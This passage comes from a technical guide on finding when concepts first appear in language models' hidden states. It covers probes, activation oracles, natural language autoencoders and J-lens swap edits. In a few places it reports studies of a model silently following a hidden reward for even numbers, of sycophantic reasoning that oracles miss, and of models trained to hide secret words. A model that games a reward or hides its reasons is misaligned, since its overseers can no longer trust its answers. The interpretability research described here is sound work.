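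For paired prompts, the shuffling should keep each grid of tokens and layers intact. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain* randomly reversed the sign of each participant's entire time course, 1,000 times. The equivalent for a language model is to swap the test and control prompts within a pair at all tokens and layers at once. This preserves the relations between neighbouring cells, which shuffling each cell independently would destroy.

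The same brain study used bootstrapping to put confidence intervals on its onset times. For prompts, the researcher randomly draws a new set of the same size from the existing prompts, allowing repeats, and estimates the onset again. The middle 95% of a few thousand such estimates is the confidence interval. If many prompts come from one template, they aren't independent, so the researcher should draw templates first and then prompts within them. Rousselet similarly draws participants first and then trials within them.

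Averaging readouts across prompts before looking for an onset can make abrupt onsets look gradual. Leckie and colleagues aligned their lists at each switch, averaged over 100 random seeds and found that the labels' readouts rose progressively before the switch. But if a label appears abruptly three tokens before the switch in one list, two before in another and one before in a third, the average also climbs progressively, in three equal steps. Finding the onset in each prompt first, and then describing the spread of onsets, distinguishes a gradual rise within prompts from abrupt onsets at different tokens.

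### What to report

So that someone else can repeat the search, a report of an onset should give the model, the reader, the layers, the accepted words, the threshold, any persistence rule, the number of prompts, and the number of samples taken from a sentence reader at each position. It should count onsets from the last token of the cue, and include their spread and the number of prompts in which the concept never appeared. Leaving out those prompts would make the reader look more reliable than it was, and would probably make the onset look earlier. The report should give the same figures for the controls, because a median onset means little if half the controls also have an onset.

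For the spider example, an invented report might read: "We used the J-lens at layer 22 of 34 and looked for 'spider', 'spiders' and capitalised forms in the top eight. In 60 pairs of prompts from 12 templates, we found an onset in 51 test prompts and 3 controls. The median onset was at the last token of the cue, the middle half of the onsets fell between that token and two tokens later, and 4 came before the cue was complete. With a top-three threshold, the median moved one token later."

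## False readings and the controls that catch them

An onset can pass all the checks so far and still be false. Suppose an oracle answers "spider" at "webs" but not at "holes" in the control prompt. The model may have identified the spider, or its hidden state may contain little more than the words "spins webs", from which the oracle inferred "spider". Changing the cue changes the oracle's answer in both cases, so comparing the paired prompts doesn't show which one occurred.

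### Probes that learn the task

This worry is older than oracles. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on finds these categories in the hidden states or just learns to assign them. Their control task keeps the words and the set of labels but assigns the labels at random. Each distinct word gets one of 45 labels and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

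selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network learns arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to access in the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises. This could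 easily mislead someone looking for the lowest layer that contains a concept.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022), which reads models with trained prompts instead of a classifier, criticises selectivity. Its method scored 74.48% on a random-label task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. The objection seems fair, since the hidden states supply the identity of the word whose label the probe memorises. A control task is best treated as a measure of how much a probe can memorise.

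When a probe reads hidden states token by token, position may be the easiest thing for it to memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Patches using states from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the study's main layers outperformed probes trained on the shuffled labels, by an average AUC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position. In the spider example, a researcher would shuffle the labels "spider" and "other animal" among states at the same position and retrain the probe.

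### Why successful decoding proves little

Hewitt and Liang pointed out that if a representation loses no information, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. This condition is realistic for language models, because the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that final-layer states almost surely determine the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe finds nothing, the reason isn't that the information is missing.

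The theorem doesn't address how hard the information is to extract. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts in a large sample were only 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. A reader with limited training data may be unable to use such small differences. Decoding is therefore informative only when compared with what the same reader could do without the model's help.

One such comparison uses an untrained copy of the model, with random weights. This copy has learned nothing about spiders, but the theorem covers it too, so its states still determine the prompt. If a probe trained on those states detects the spider about as well as one trained on the real model's states, the probe is inferring the spider from information about the prompt rather than reading a concept the model has computed.

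### Text inversion

An oracle is a language model, so it can connect web-spinning with spiders without learning about spiders from labelled examples. Recovering "spins webs" by text inversion is therefore enough for it to answer "spider".

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured how well a reader model could answer questions without hidden states. They gave it the original text and the question, then compared its answers with those of two methods that use hidden states. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

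| Model | Text only | Reader trained on LatentQA, all positions | Patchscopes, one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 64% | 38% |
| Ministral-8B | 68% | 61% | 27% |

On average, the hidden states gave no advantage, so high scores on these questions can't show that a reader finds anything beyond the text.

To check whether inversion was feasible, Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to rebuild the text from the states after layer 15 and passed its reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model. The Llama model answered 82% of the currency questions correctly, compared with 79% for the LatentQA reader, and 76% of the questions about athletes' sports, compared with 84%. Reading from a single position made the reconstructions less accurate but didn't prevent inversion, since they still led to 44% correct answers on currencies, compared with 31% for Patchscopes.

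When the goal is to find where a concept first appears, the text-only baseline should be given only the words up to the token being read. At "webs", any capable model will answer "spider" from those words alone, so the same answer from the oracle isn't evidence that the target model had made the inference, though the oracle may still have read it from the hidden state.

A better control keeps the text the same and changes the model. Torrielli and colleagues gave identical prompts to their three copies of one model, which hide "moon", "ship" and "snow" respectively. The prompts contained none of these words. At positions in these prompts, the NLA named the copy's own word 12 to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. If the NLA had only been inverting the text, it would have given the same answers for all three copies.

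### Facts that are only in the weights

Li and colleagues designed PersonaQA to separate what a reader finds in hidden states from what it can infer from the text. They trained target models on biographies of made-up people, covering six attributes such as country of origin and favourite food. The test prompt names the person but not the attribute, so the answer is in the target's weights and nowhere in the text. These are the results for country of origin, using Llama:

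| Version | How the facts relate to the names | Text only | LatentQA reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | They fit what the name suggests | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled | Researchers reassigned them | 2% | 3% |
| Fantasy | Both people and attributes are invented | 0% | 0% |

The reader did well only when the name revealed the answer. When it received hidden states from a target model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

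The reverse test gives stronger evidence against the reader. Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the reader but not to the target, so a faithful reader should have found none of them in the target's hidden states. It still gave the "correct" favourite food 45% of the time. Their extended dataset has at most ten possible answers per attribute, so guessing explains part of this but probably not all of it.

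Karvonen and colleagues later got more encouraging results with activation oracles. They rebuilt the shuffled version with 100 people, used prompts of the form "My name is Maria Silva", and gave the oracle the hidden states at all positions. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained reader to about 14% with one trained on their full data, and on Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. The oracles had never seen the facts, and the names revealed little about them, so the improvement probably comes from the hidden states.

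Fourteen percent is still low, but the reader may not be the only cause. The open target models recalled facts about these people unreliably. They answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly, but scored near chance when the same facts were put as yes-or-no questions. A model given only someone's name also may not retrieve their favourite food, and then even a perfect reader would find nothing.

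A researcher could adapt this design to the spider example. One copy of the target model learns that Maria Silva keeps a spider, and a second learns that she keeps a dog. Both then get the prompt "The number of legs on Maria Silva's pet is". An oracle trained on the original model cannot infer the animal from the text, so if it answers "spider" for the first copy and "dog" for the second, it must be using the hidden states. This would validate the oracle for recalled animals in general, though the oracle could still use text inversion on the prompt about webs.

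### Vague and invented answers

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli and colleagues, March 2026) tests the released Qwen3 oracles on three tasks where text inversion can't help. The oracles were at or near chance on all three. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target wrote it, they gave the same few numbers regardless of the problem. They couldn't reliably recognise reasoning that justified an answer chosen to please the user but never mentioned the user. They also couldn't identify what was confusing the target when a logic puzzle lacked essential information.

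The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to backtrack. But when the researchers edited the reasoning, they found that the correct answers mostly repeated keywords close to the tokens the oracle was reading. In a separate case study on topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered mostly from its own knowledge. The recommended control is to ask the same question without supplying any hidden states. If the oracle gives the same answer, it didn't need the hidden states to produce it.

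Bauer and colleagues replied that near-chance results on tasks such as detecting flattery are largely a calibration problem. Their main evidence is that the oracle's logits separated flattering replies from others well, even though its answers were no better than chance. This is a good objection for yes-or-no questions, and it means accuracy alone is never enough to dismiss an oracle. It doesn't apply to the arithmetic task, where the oracle wrote numbers, or to the edited reasoning. A high AUC also doesn't show whether the oracle separated the replies by the target's motive or by differences in their wording.

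Asking an oracle for its confidence doesn't help catch false readings. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on models that hide a secret word. One oracle reported 100% confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer. When the researchers repeated the question twenty times, the correct answer came up in 75% of the samples and the incorrect one in 10%. Scoring each of the 20 possible words directly worked best, and it more than doubled accuracy on some oracles. In free-text answers, generic words such as "secret" had been taking probability from the right word.

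Every model in that test had one of the 20 words as its hidden word, so there was always a correct answer. The spider prompt has no correct answer before the cue, so anyone measuring an onset needs to calibrate the scores on states from both before and after the cue.

### Confabulation in natural language autoencoders

NLAs also produce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims from NLA descriptions of ordinary texts and check them against the texts. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a historical source that the text never mentions. Most false claims were still related to the topic. In the spider example, "spider" is a specific claim, so it deserves more suspicion than a theme such as "the text is about animals."

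*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims made by four released NLAs. When a text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the NLA correctly described a sentence about someone's real name but offered several invented names. Even so, another model given the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten options 97 to 99% of the time.

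Those rates overstate how often an NLA is wrong about the model. Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it, so they could count a correct description of an unspoken plan as unsupported. Researchers usually want an NLA to reveal unspoken content, and a check against the text can't distinguish correct claims about that content from false ones.

It isn't clear whether more training makes confabulation worse. The rate of false claims stayed flat in Claude's NLAs, but Lek and colleagues found that confabulation rose with reconstruction quality in three open models (correlations between 0.78 and 0.96). But their measure also counts writing defects, and two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly even if neither causes the other.

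*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the hidden state. If the describer wrote "lobster" whenever a state was about spiders, and the reconstructor always turned "lobster" back into a spider state, reconstruction would be perfect even though the descriptions were false. The initial training on summaries and the penalty for drifting from it make such a code unlikely, but the reconstruction score does nothing to prevent it.

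Training can also fail to reward a true description. Lek and colleagues show that, for states of length one, the lowest achievable average error for a description z is

error = 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the states that fit the description. Suppose a state is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). With no description, the average is (0, 0) and the error is 2. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four, but the average of the other two is still (0, 0), so the error stays at 2. The describer gains nothing by including it. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions that help remove noise from a state, which does give credit for "horizontal". In their tests it limited the growth of confabulation and kept much of the gain in useful information.

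Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct remedy, using a language model to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones during the last 50 steps of training. The descriptions became considerably more accurate, although doing this throughout training had made them vague. The descriptions also became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the hidden states. An injected concept has no basis in the text, so training an NLA to stick to the text may suppress some genuine readings too.

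Checking claims about the model's reasoning is harder. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a square marking the right option, then one with the square on a wrong option. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether its answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from the NLA's description whether the square had influenced the model. Scores on this test didn't improve after the first 100 training steps, or with any of the new NLA designs. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

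### Whether repetition makes a claim more credible

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several of these tokens were more likely to be true. They use this as a rule of thumb, and it works well against random inventions. But a false claim can also recur, because errors at neighbouring tokens, like chance hits in neighbouring cells, are not independent, especially since the same describer reads every token.

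Suppose a true claim has a 60% chance of appearing in any one description and a false claim has a 20% chance. If descriptions were independent, finding the claim at three tokens would favour truth by (0.6/0.2)³, or 27 to 1. Now suppose that any claim, true or false, has an 80% chance of appearing at each following token once it has appeared. The ratio becomes

(0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 3

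This is no more than a single mention would give. If true and false claims were equally common to begin with, the probability that the claim is true would be 75% instead of 96%. Real descriptions are probably somewhere in between.

Recurrence alone can't distinguish a true reading from an error repeated across similar states. Requiring recurrence can also reject a true reading, as a persistence rule can. For example, Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs named the secret word in Taboo far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else.

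Repeated mentions of a concept are stronger evidence when a comparison rules out a general bias in the readings. When Claude unexpectedly switched to Russian or another language, the NLA's early mentions of that language were more convincing because mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. A general tendency to talk about languages would have raised both. In contrast, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found the word "book" in 40% of the readings from Qwen2.5-7B models for which a different word was correct, so finding "book" at ten tokens in a row there would be very weak evidence.

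Near-identical texts make a stricter test. Lek and colleagues give the example of "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentions only the loan fits both sentences, so it gets no credit for identifying the lender. In the spider prompt, the researcher could change "webs" and check whether "spider" disappears from the descriptions of later tokens, even though those tokens are unchanged. This test doesn't rule out text inversion, which needs the controls with different weights. Agreement with a probe or a separately trained NLA would also help, as long as the probe or NLA didn't learn from the same faulty examples.

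### Readers that stop reporting a concept

The opposite failure is a blank readout when the concept is there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book", then trained a separate oracle on each copy's hidden states. One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be the best at reading it, but it was the worst. For models that give hints about their word, with no ordinary conversations in their fine-tuning data, the recovery rates were:

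| Oracle's training states came from | Secret word recovered |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

In a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. The failing oracles often remained confident in some other word, so their confidence could not be used to detect the failure. For models trained to refuse all questions about the word, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

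The information does reach the oracle. A probe on its late hidden states identified the word well above chance, and undoing the fine-tuning in the oracle's layers 18 to 23 raised the word's probability again. Plausibly, the oracle learned to treat "leaf" as background because the word was present in all of its training states, whatever the question. This wouldn't explain why oracles trained on other words also fell from 94% to 71%, which looks like a more general loss. All the experiments used one base model and five words, so the size of the effect for other models or words is unknown.

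A suspect model is best read with both a probe and an oracle trained on the original version, if one exists. As a positive control, the researcher can also inject a known concept into the target and check that the reader reports it. When Bazzani and Mossing injected concepts at layer 12, their basic NLA reported them more reliably from states at layers 12 or 18 than at layer 24, where it was trained. The layer can matter just as much for an oracle. On Qwen3.6-27B, the calibration study's oracle was right 41% of the time with states from 75% of the depth and only 6% with states from the middle.

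### Which control to use

| Symptom | Likely cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A probe also does well on random labels | It memorises words or positions | Use a simpler probe; shuffle labels within each position; probe an untrained copy of the model |
| A text-only model gives the same answer | Text inversion is possible | Keep the text and change the weights; test facts that are only in the weights |
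| An oracle gives the same answer with no hidden states, or with unrelated ones | It answers from its own knowledge or habit | Discount that answer; compare its score with the score on unrelated states |
| An oracle answers "No" to everything | Its threshold is in the wrong place | Compare logits and report the AUC |
| An oracle's answers are too vague to check | The question is too open, or the reader is too weak | Score a fixed list of candidates, including on states from before the cue |
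| An NLA gives a detail that isn't in the text | Confabulation, or a real inference by the model | Compare near-identical prompts; check with a probe or a second NLA |
| A claim recurs at neighbouring tokens | A lasting concept, or an error the states share | Change the cue and keep the later words; count related control concepts |
| The reader finds nothing | A blind spot, the wrong layer, or no concept | Use an oracle trained on the original model; try other layers; inject a known concept |

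## Testing whether the model uses what was read

A readout can pass all of these controls and still detect something the model hardly uses, like the number of open brackets in the bracket-closing models. To test for use, a researcher changes a hidden state, runs the later layers from the changed state, and checks whether the output changes as predicted from the readout.

### Patching, ablation and steering

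Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The number of legs on the animal that makes honey is", which should continue with "6", and save the state at "honey" after layer 20. The researcher then runs the spider prompt and puts the saved state at "webs":

h(webs, 20) ← h'(honey, 20)

If the answer changes from 8 to 6, the state at this token and layer affects the answer. This doesn't show that a representation of "bee" caused the change, because the saved state also contains the word "honey" and anything else that differs between the prompts. For instance, patching the embedding has exactly the same effect as typing "honey" instead of "webs".

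Ablation removes one direction from the state. If v is a direction of length one, such as the J-lens direction for "spider" after rescaling, the edit is

h ← h − (v · h) v

Steering adds a direction instead, with a strength α:

h ← h + α v

Ablation can show that a model needs something, but many kinds of damage would stop it from answering "8", whereas damage is a much less likely explanation for an edit that makes it answer "6". Ablation is more useful for comparing tasks. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token across a band of layers, but kept those for words the model was about to output. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect to almost zero, while scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly changed.

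Patching can also change one quantity without copying a whole state. For the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states over many prompts in which the first intermediate result was 21, and over many in which it was some other number. They then added the difference between the averages to the state at a single layer. If the other number is 30, the answer should change from 49 to 67. Replacing 21 changed the answer only at around 71% of the model's depth. Replacing 42 worked at around 79%, and replacing 49 only in the last few layers. The J-lens had shown each number at the same depth, so here two independent methods agree on when the model uses each number. Replacing 21 stops working in later layers probably because the model has already doubled it.

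### The J-lens swap

Gurnee and colleagues also devised an edit that exchanges two concepts and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone. Each word has a J-lens direction in each layer. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant". The swap is

c = V⁺ h

h_new = h + V (σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. Multiplying h by V⁺ gives c, the two coefficients that bring the weighted sum of the "spider" and "ant" directions closest to h, and σ swaps them. The part of h perpendicular to both directions stays the same.

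Suppose a state has three numbers, h = (4.6, 0.8, 7), and the directions are (1, 0, 0) for "spider" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant". Four times the "spider" direction plus one times the "ant" direction gives (4.6, 0.8, 0), so c = (4, 1).

| State | Amount of "spider" | Amount of "ant" | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 1 | (4.6, 0.8, 7) |
| After the swap | 1 | 4 | (3.4, 3.2, 7) |
| After a double-strength swap | −2 | 7 | (2.2, 5.6, 7) |

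The third number never changes. The pseudoinverse is needed because the "spider" and "ant" directions overlap. The inner product of h with the "spider" direction is 4.6, but 0.6 of this comes from "ant".

A double-strength swap multiplies the whole change by two. It can make a weak edit succeed, but in this example it also leaves a negative amount of "spider", which may rarely occur in normal use.

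### The spider experiment

Gurnee and colleagues first confirmed that "spider" was readable at the relevant tokens in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token of the prompt and held the new values in place. The model's top prediction changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

The researchers had not written "six" into the hidden states, so the simplest explanation is that the later layers retrieved the number of legs for whichever animal those states represented.

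A similar edit worked when the intermediate concept and the answer were in different languages. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big", while the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

Gurnee and colleagues then tried the method on 50 two-step factual prompts. For each prompt, they replaced the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category and counted the swap as a success only if the answer implied by the new concept became the model's top prediction. The swap succeeded on 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high for such a strict criterion, since an edit that merely disrupted the model would rarely produce that specific answer.

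A larger test suggests why other swaps fail. The researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in prompts that asked different things about it, such as a country's capital, language and continent. At normal strength, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of the 48 with countries and none of the 48 with numbers. At double strength, it worked in 101. After a failed swap, the model usually gave its original answer, and failures were most common where the J-lens direction had been weak before the swap. The model may have stored those concepts along other directions that the edit hardly changed, so a failed swap is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept.

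### Whether the J-lens directions are special

For these swaps, Gurnee and colleagues used J-lens directions, which are derived from their effect on the model's words. A different representation of the same concept might work as well or better, so they also built one without the J-lens. For an intermediate such as China, they averaged the hidden state over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. They split the resulting probe direction into two parts. One was a combination of 25 J-lens directions, which typically accounted for 10 to 15% of the probe direction's variance, and the other was the remainder.

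| What they swapped, on 90 two-step prompts | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The part made of J-lens directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The small part had most of the effect. The last row suggests that when the remainder changes the answer, it is mostly because later layers turn the new concept into J-lens coordinates, which then affect the answer.

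Some of the drop from 28% to 6% may be due to a conflict that the edit itself creates, though. Holding the coordinates at their original values keeps supplying the original country in every layer, while the remainder indicates the new one. The comparison between 61% and 28% doesn't have this problem.

### Testing the first token

The swaps in the spider experiment and on the 50 prompts act at every token. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* does the same and notes that the lens has no position index, so the researcher has to choose where to apply an edit. Editing every token is a good test of whether a concept matters at all, but it can't show that the state where the concept first appears matters. If "spider" is readable at both "webs" and "is", the edit changes both, and the change at "is" alone might have produced the "6".

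To test the onset, a researcher can edit only the hidden states at "webs" in one run and only those at later tokens in another. Suppose the onset is at layer 15. The first run holds the swapped values at "webs" from layer 15 upwards, because the next layers could otherwise restore "spider" from the words "spins webs". The model then computes all the states at "is" as usual from their inputs. The second run leaves "webs" unedited and holds the swapped values at "is".

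| Edit only "webs" | Edit only later tokens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | The answer depends on the state at "webs"; the edit misses the form in which later tokens use it |
| 8 | 6 | The later tokens work out the spider for themselves |
| 6 | 6 | "Webs" passes the spider on, and the later tokens use it |
| 8 | 8 | Either copy is enough, or the edit is too weak |

If neither edit works alone, the researcher can edit both places together. A change to "6" then suggests redundant copies. If both edits work alone, the researcher can swap the animal at "webs" while keeping the original J-lens coordinates at "is". If the answer goes back to "8", the effect of the edit at "webs" probably passes through those coordinates.

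It's better to measure the change in logits than to record only the top answer. Let D be the logit for "6" minus the logit for "8". The share of the full effect that comes from editing the onset alone is

(D_onset − D_original) / (D_all − D_original)

If D is −4 before any edit, 3 after editing every token and 1 after editing only "webs", the share is 5/7, or about 71%. The shares for different tokens don't have to add up to 100%, because one copy can compensate for another. The researcher also needs control edits of the same size, such as swapping two unrelated words at "webs", or swapping "spider" and "ant" at an earlier token.

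*MicroLens* (2026) tests this on Gemma-3-4B-it with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", so the model has to go from Dallas to Texas to Austin. At "Dallas", the J-lens ranks Texas in its top five from about layer 7, compared with layer 22 for the logit lens. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at "Dallas" makes the model answer "Sacramento", California's capital. An edit at the token where the state is first readable is therefore enough to change which state the model uses and which capital it gives.

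The same swap fails at the last token, "is", even though the J-lens ranks "Texas" first there at layer 25. The model names a state instead of its capital. According to *MicroLens*, "is" has by then received information about the U.S. state from "Dallas", and copying the whole hidden state from another prompt works at that point. The last token therefore contains what the model needs for a different answer, but the J-lens directions for "Texas" and "California" don't capture all of it. Someone who tried only this swap at the last token could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that token's hidden state, so a whole-state patch is worth trying before accepting a negative result.

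### From an edited description to a steering vector

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) makes it possible to edit a hidden state by editing text. With D for its describer and R for its reconstructor, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build a steering vector as follows:

1. Sample a description z of the hidden state.
2. Change the relevant words to get an edited description z'.
3. Turn both descriptions into vectors and subtract: Δ = R(z') − R(z).
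4. Rescale Δ and add it to the original state: h ← h + α ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

If h has length 100 and α is 0.5, the added vector has length 50. Neither reconstruction is perfect, but subtracting one from the other cancels the errors they share. Adding the difference to h also keeps the information that the description left out. Replacing h with a rescaled R(z') is simpler but discards that information, and it did not change Claude Opus 4.6's output when the researchers tried it on a planned rhyme.

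The steering method was applied to a toy problem. A user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd integer between 0 and 100, but a formula inside an XML tag in the system prompt rewards even numbers. The model always gives an odd number without the formula, but with it the model almost always gives an even one, such as 42, and never mentions the reward.

The reward was prominent in the NLA's descriptions at one token, the ">" that closes the tag. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled five descriptions of the state there, changed "reward" to "penalty" in each, and averaged the resulting vectors. They added the average to the hidden state at that token only and let the model answer. They did this ten times with new descriptions. The edit raised the rate of odd answers more than a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

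This result is more informative because the ">" token comes before the user's request. The causal mask prevents its state from containing the request for an odd number or a decision about how to answer it, so later tokens must combine the edited information with the request. The edit also changed only the words about reward and penalty, so it didn't add a direct instruction to say "odd" or any particular number.

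It could still have done so indirectly, because the reconstructor is also a language model. When it reads that even numbers are penalised, it might produce a vector that also favours odd ones, which would leave the target model less to work out. Comparing Δ with a direction for "odd" and removing any overlap before steering would help check this.

The experiment shows that the state at one token can influence the answer, but the researchers chose that token for its clear descriptions, not because the concept first appeared there. The original behaviour is also fragile. Changing the size of the reward greatly changes how often the model gives even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface.

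### Readable but unused

The Spanish passage from the Claude study was one of eight that Gurnee and colleagues used to compare tasks that depend on the same information. The passage never names its own language. They swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question:

| Task | Original answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name an author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
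| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether it switches language partway through | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the passage. Across the eight passages, the model's reports and inferences changed to match the swap on almost every trial, while its continuations and its detection of the inserted sentence hardly changed. Because "Spanish" was about equally readable in all the tasks, a readout couldn't have shown which answers depended on it.

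The experiment shows that the word-like "Spanish" component in the question's states controls the report but not the continuation. It doesn't show that the model writes Spanish without representing the language, because the swap covered only the question. The states in the passage still contained ordinary evidence of Spanish, and the model could have used those directly to continue in Spanish.

In the line-width experiment, Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at every token, replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties. The model's answer changed from 46 to 65 when they asked for the length of a line, and from "F" to "S" when they asked for the first letter of that number. When the model only had to continue the text, it broke the line in the same place as before. The lens had shown no numbers during that task, so there was probably little to swap. The language experiment is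 therefore the clearer case of a concept that can be read but isn't used.

The layers at which a concept matters can also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Over 63 such items, removing the implied concept in the early part of the J-lens's useful range hardly affected the model's ability to name it. But when the model was supposed to avoid the concept, the same edit made the model name it about five times as often. Removing the concept in later layers made the model less likely to name it in both tasks. Testing only whether the model could say "France" would have missed the earlier layers' role in avoiding the concept.

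### Whether the swap includes the answer

Even a successful swap might not show that the model reasons from the new concept. Spiders have eight legs and ants have six, so the direction for "spider" might overlap with the direction for "8", and the direction for "ant" with the direction for "6". Swapping the animals would then partly swap the answers, even if the model didn't work out the number of legs from the animal. The same could happen if "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for French things.

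Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediate concepts or the answers in different ranges of layers. If the animal swap worked only because it included part of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth. This is good evidence that a hidden answer doesn't explain the effect in general, though it could still do so for some prompts.

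Arithmetic is a more direct test, because the same number can play two roles. In the prompt with the intermediate results 21 and 42, replacing 42 with 63 made the answer 70 (63 + 7) much more likely. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. If the direction for "63" had included an answer, it should have favoured the same one both times.

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, developed a test that separates these explanations for whole-state patches. In the original input of their example, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the second input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They insert an internal message from the second input into the run on the original input and ask where the football is. The model outputs "room" if its receiving part ignores the message, "kitchen" if the message already contains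 a finished answer, and "hospital" if the receiving part uses only Bill's name from the message and retrieves his location from the original input.

An ordinary patch often can't distinguish the last two possibilities because both lead to the same answer. He and Wu trained two models that differed only in their training data. One passed on finished answers and the other combined the message with its own information, but accuracy, ablation and an ordinary patch gave the same results for both. In their main models, editing in a new message produced the combined answer in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without the edit. These models are small and their parts can communicate only through a designated channel, so they are much easier to test than Claude.

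The researcher can adapt the spider prompt in the same way, with "The number of wings on the animal that makes honey is" (answer 4) as the second prompt. They then replace the state at "webs" in the prompt about the spider's legs with the state at "honey" from the second prompt. The model outputs 8 if the patch has no effect, 4 if it copies the second prompt's answer, and 6 if it takes only the bee from the patch and looks up its number of legs.

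### Whether steering only promotes a word

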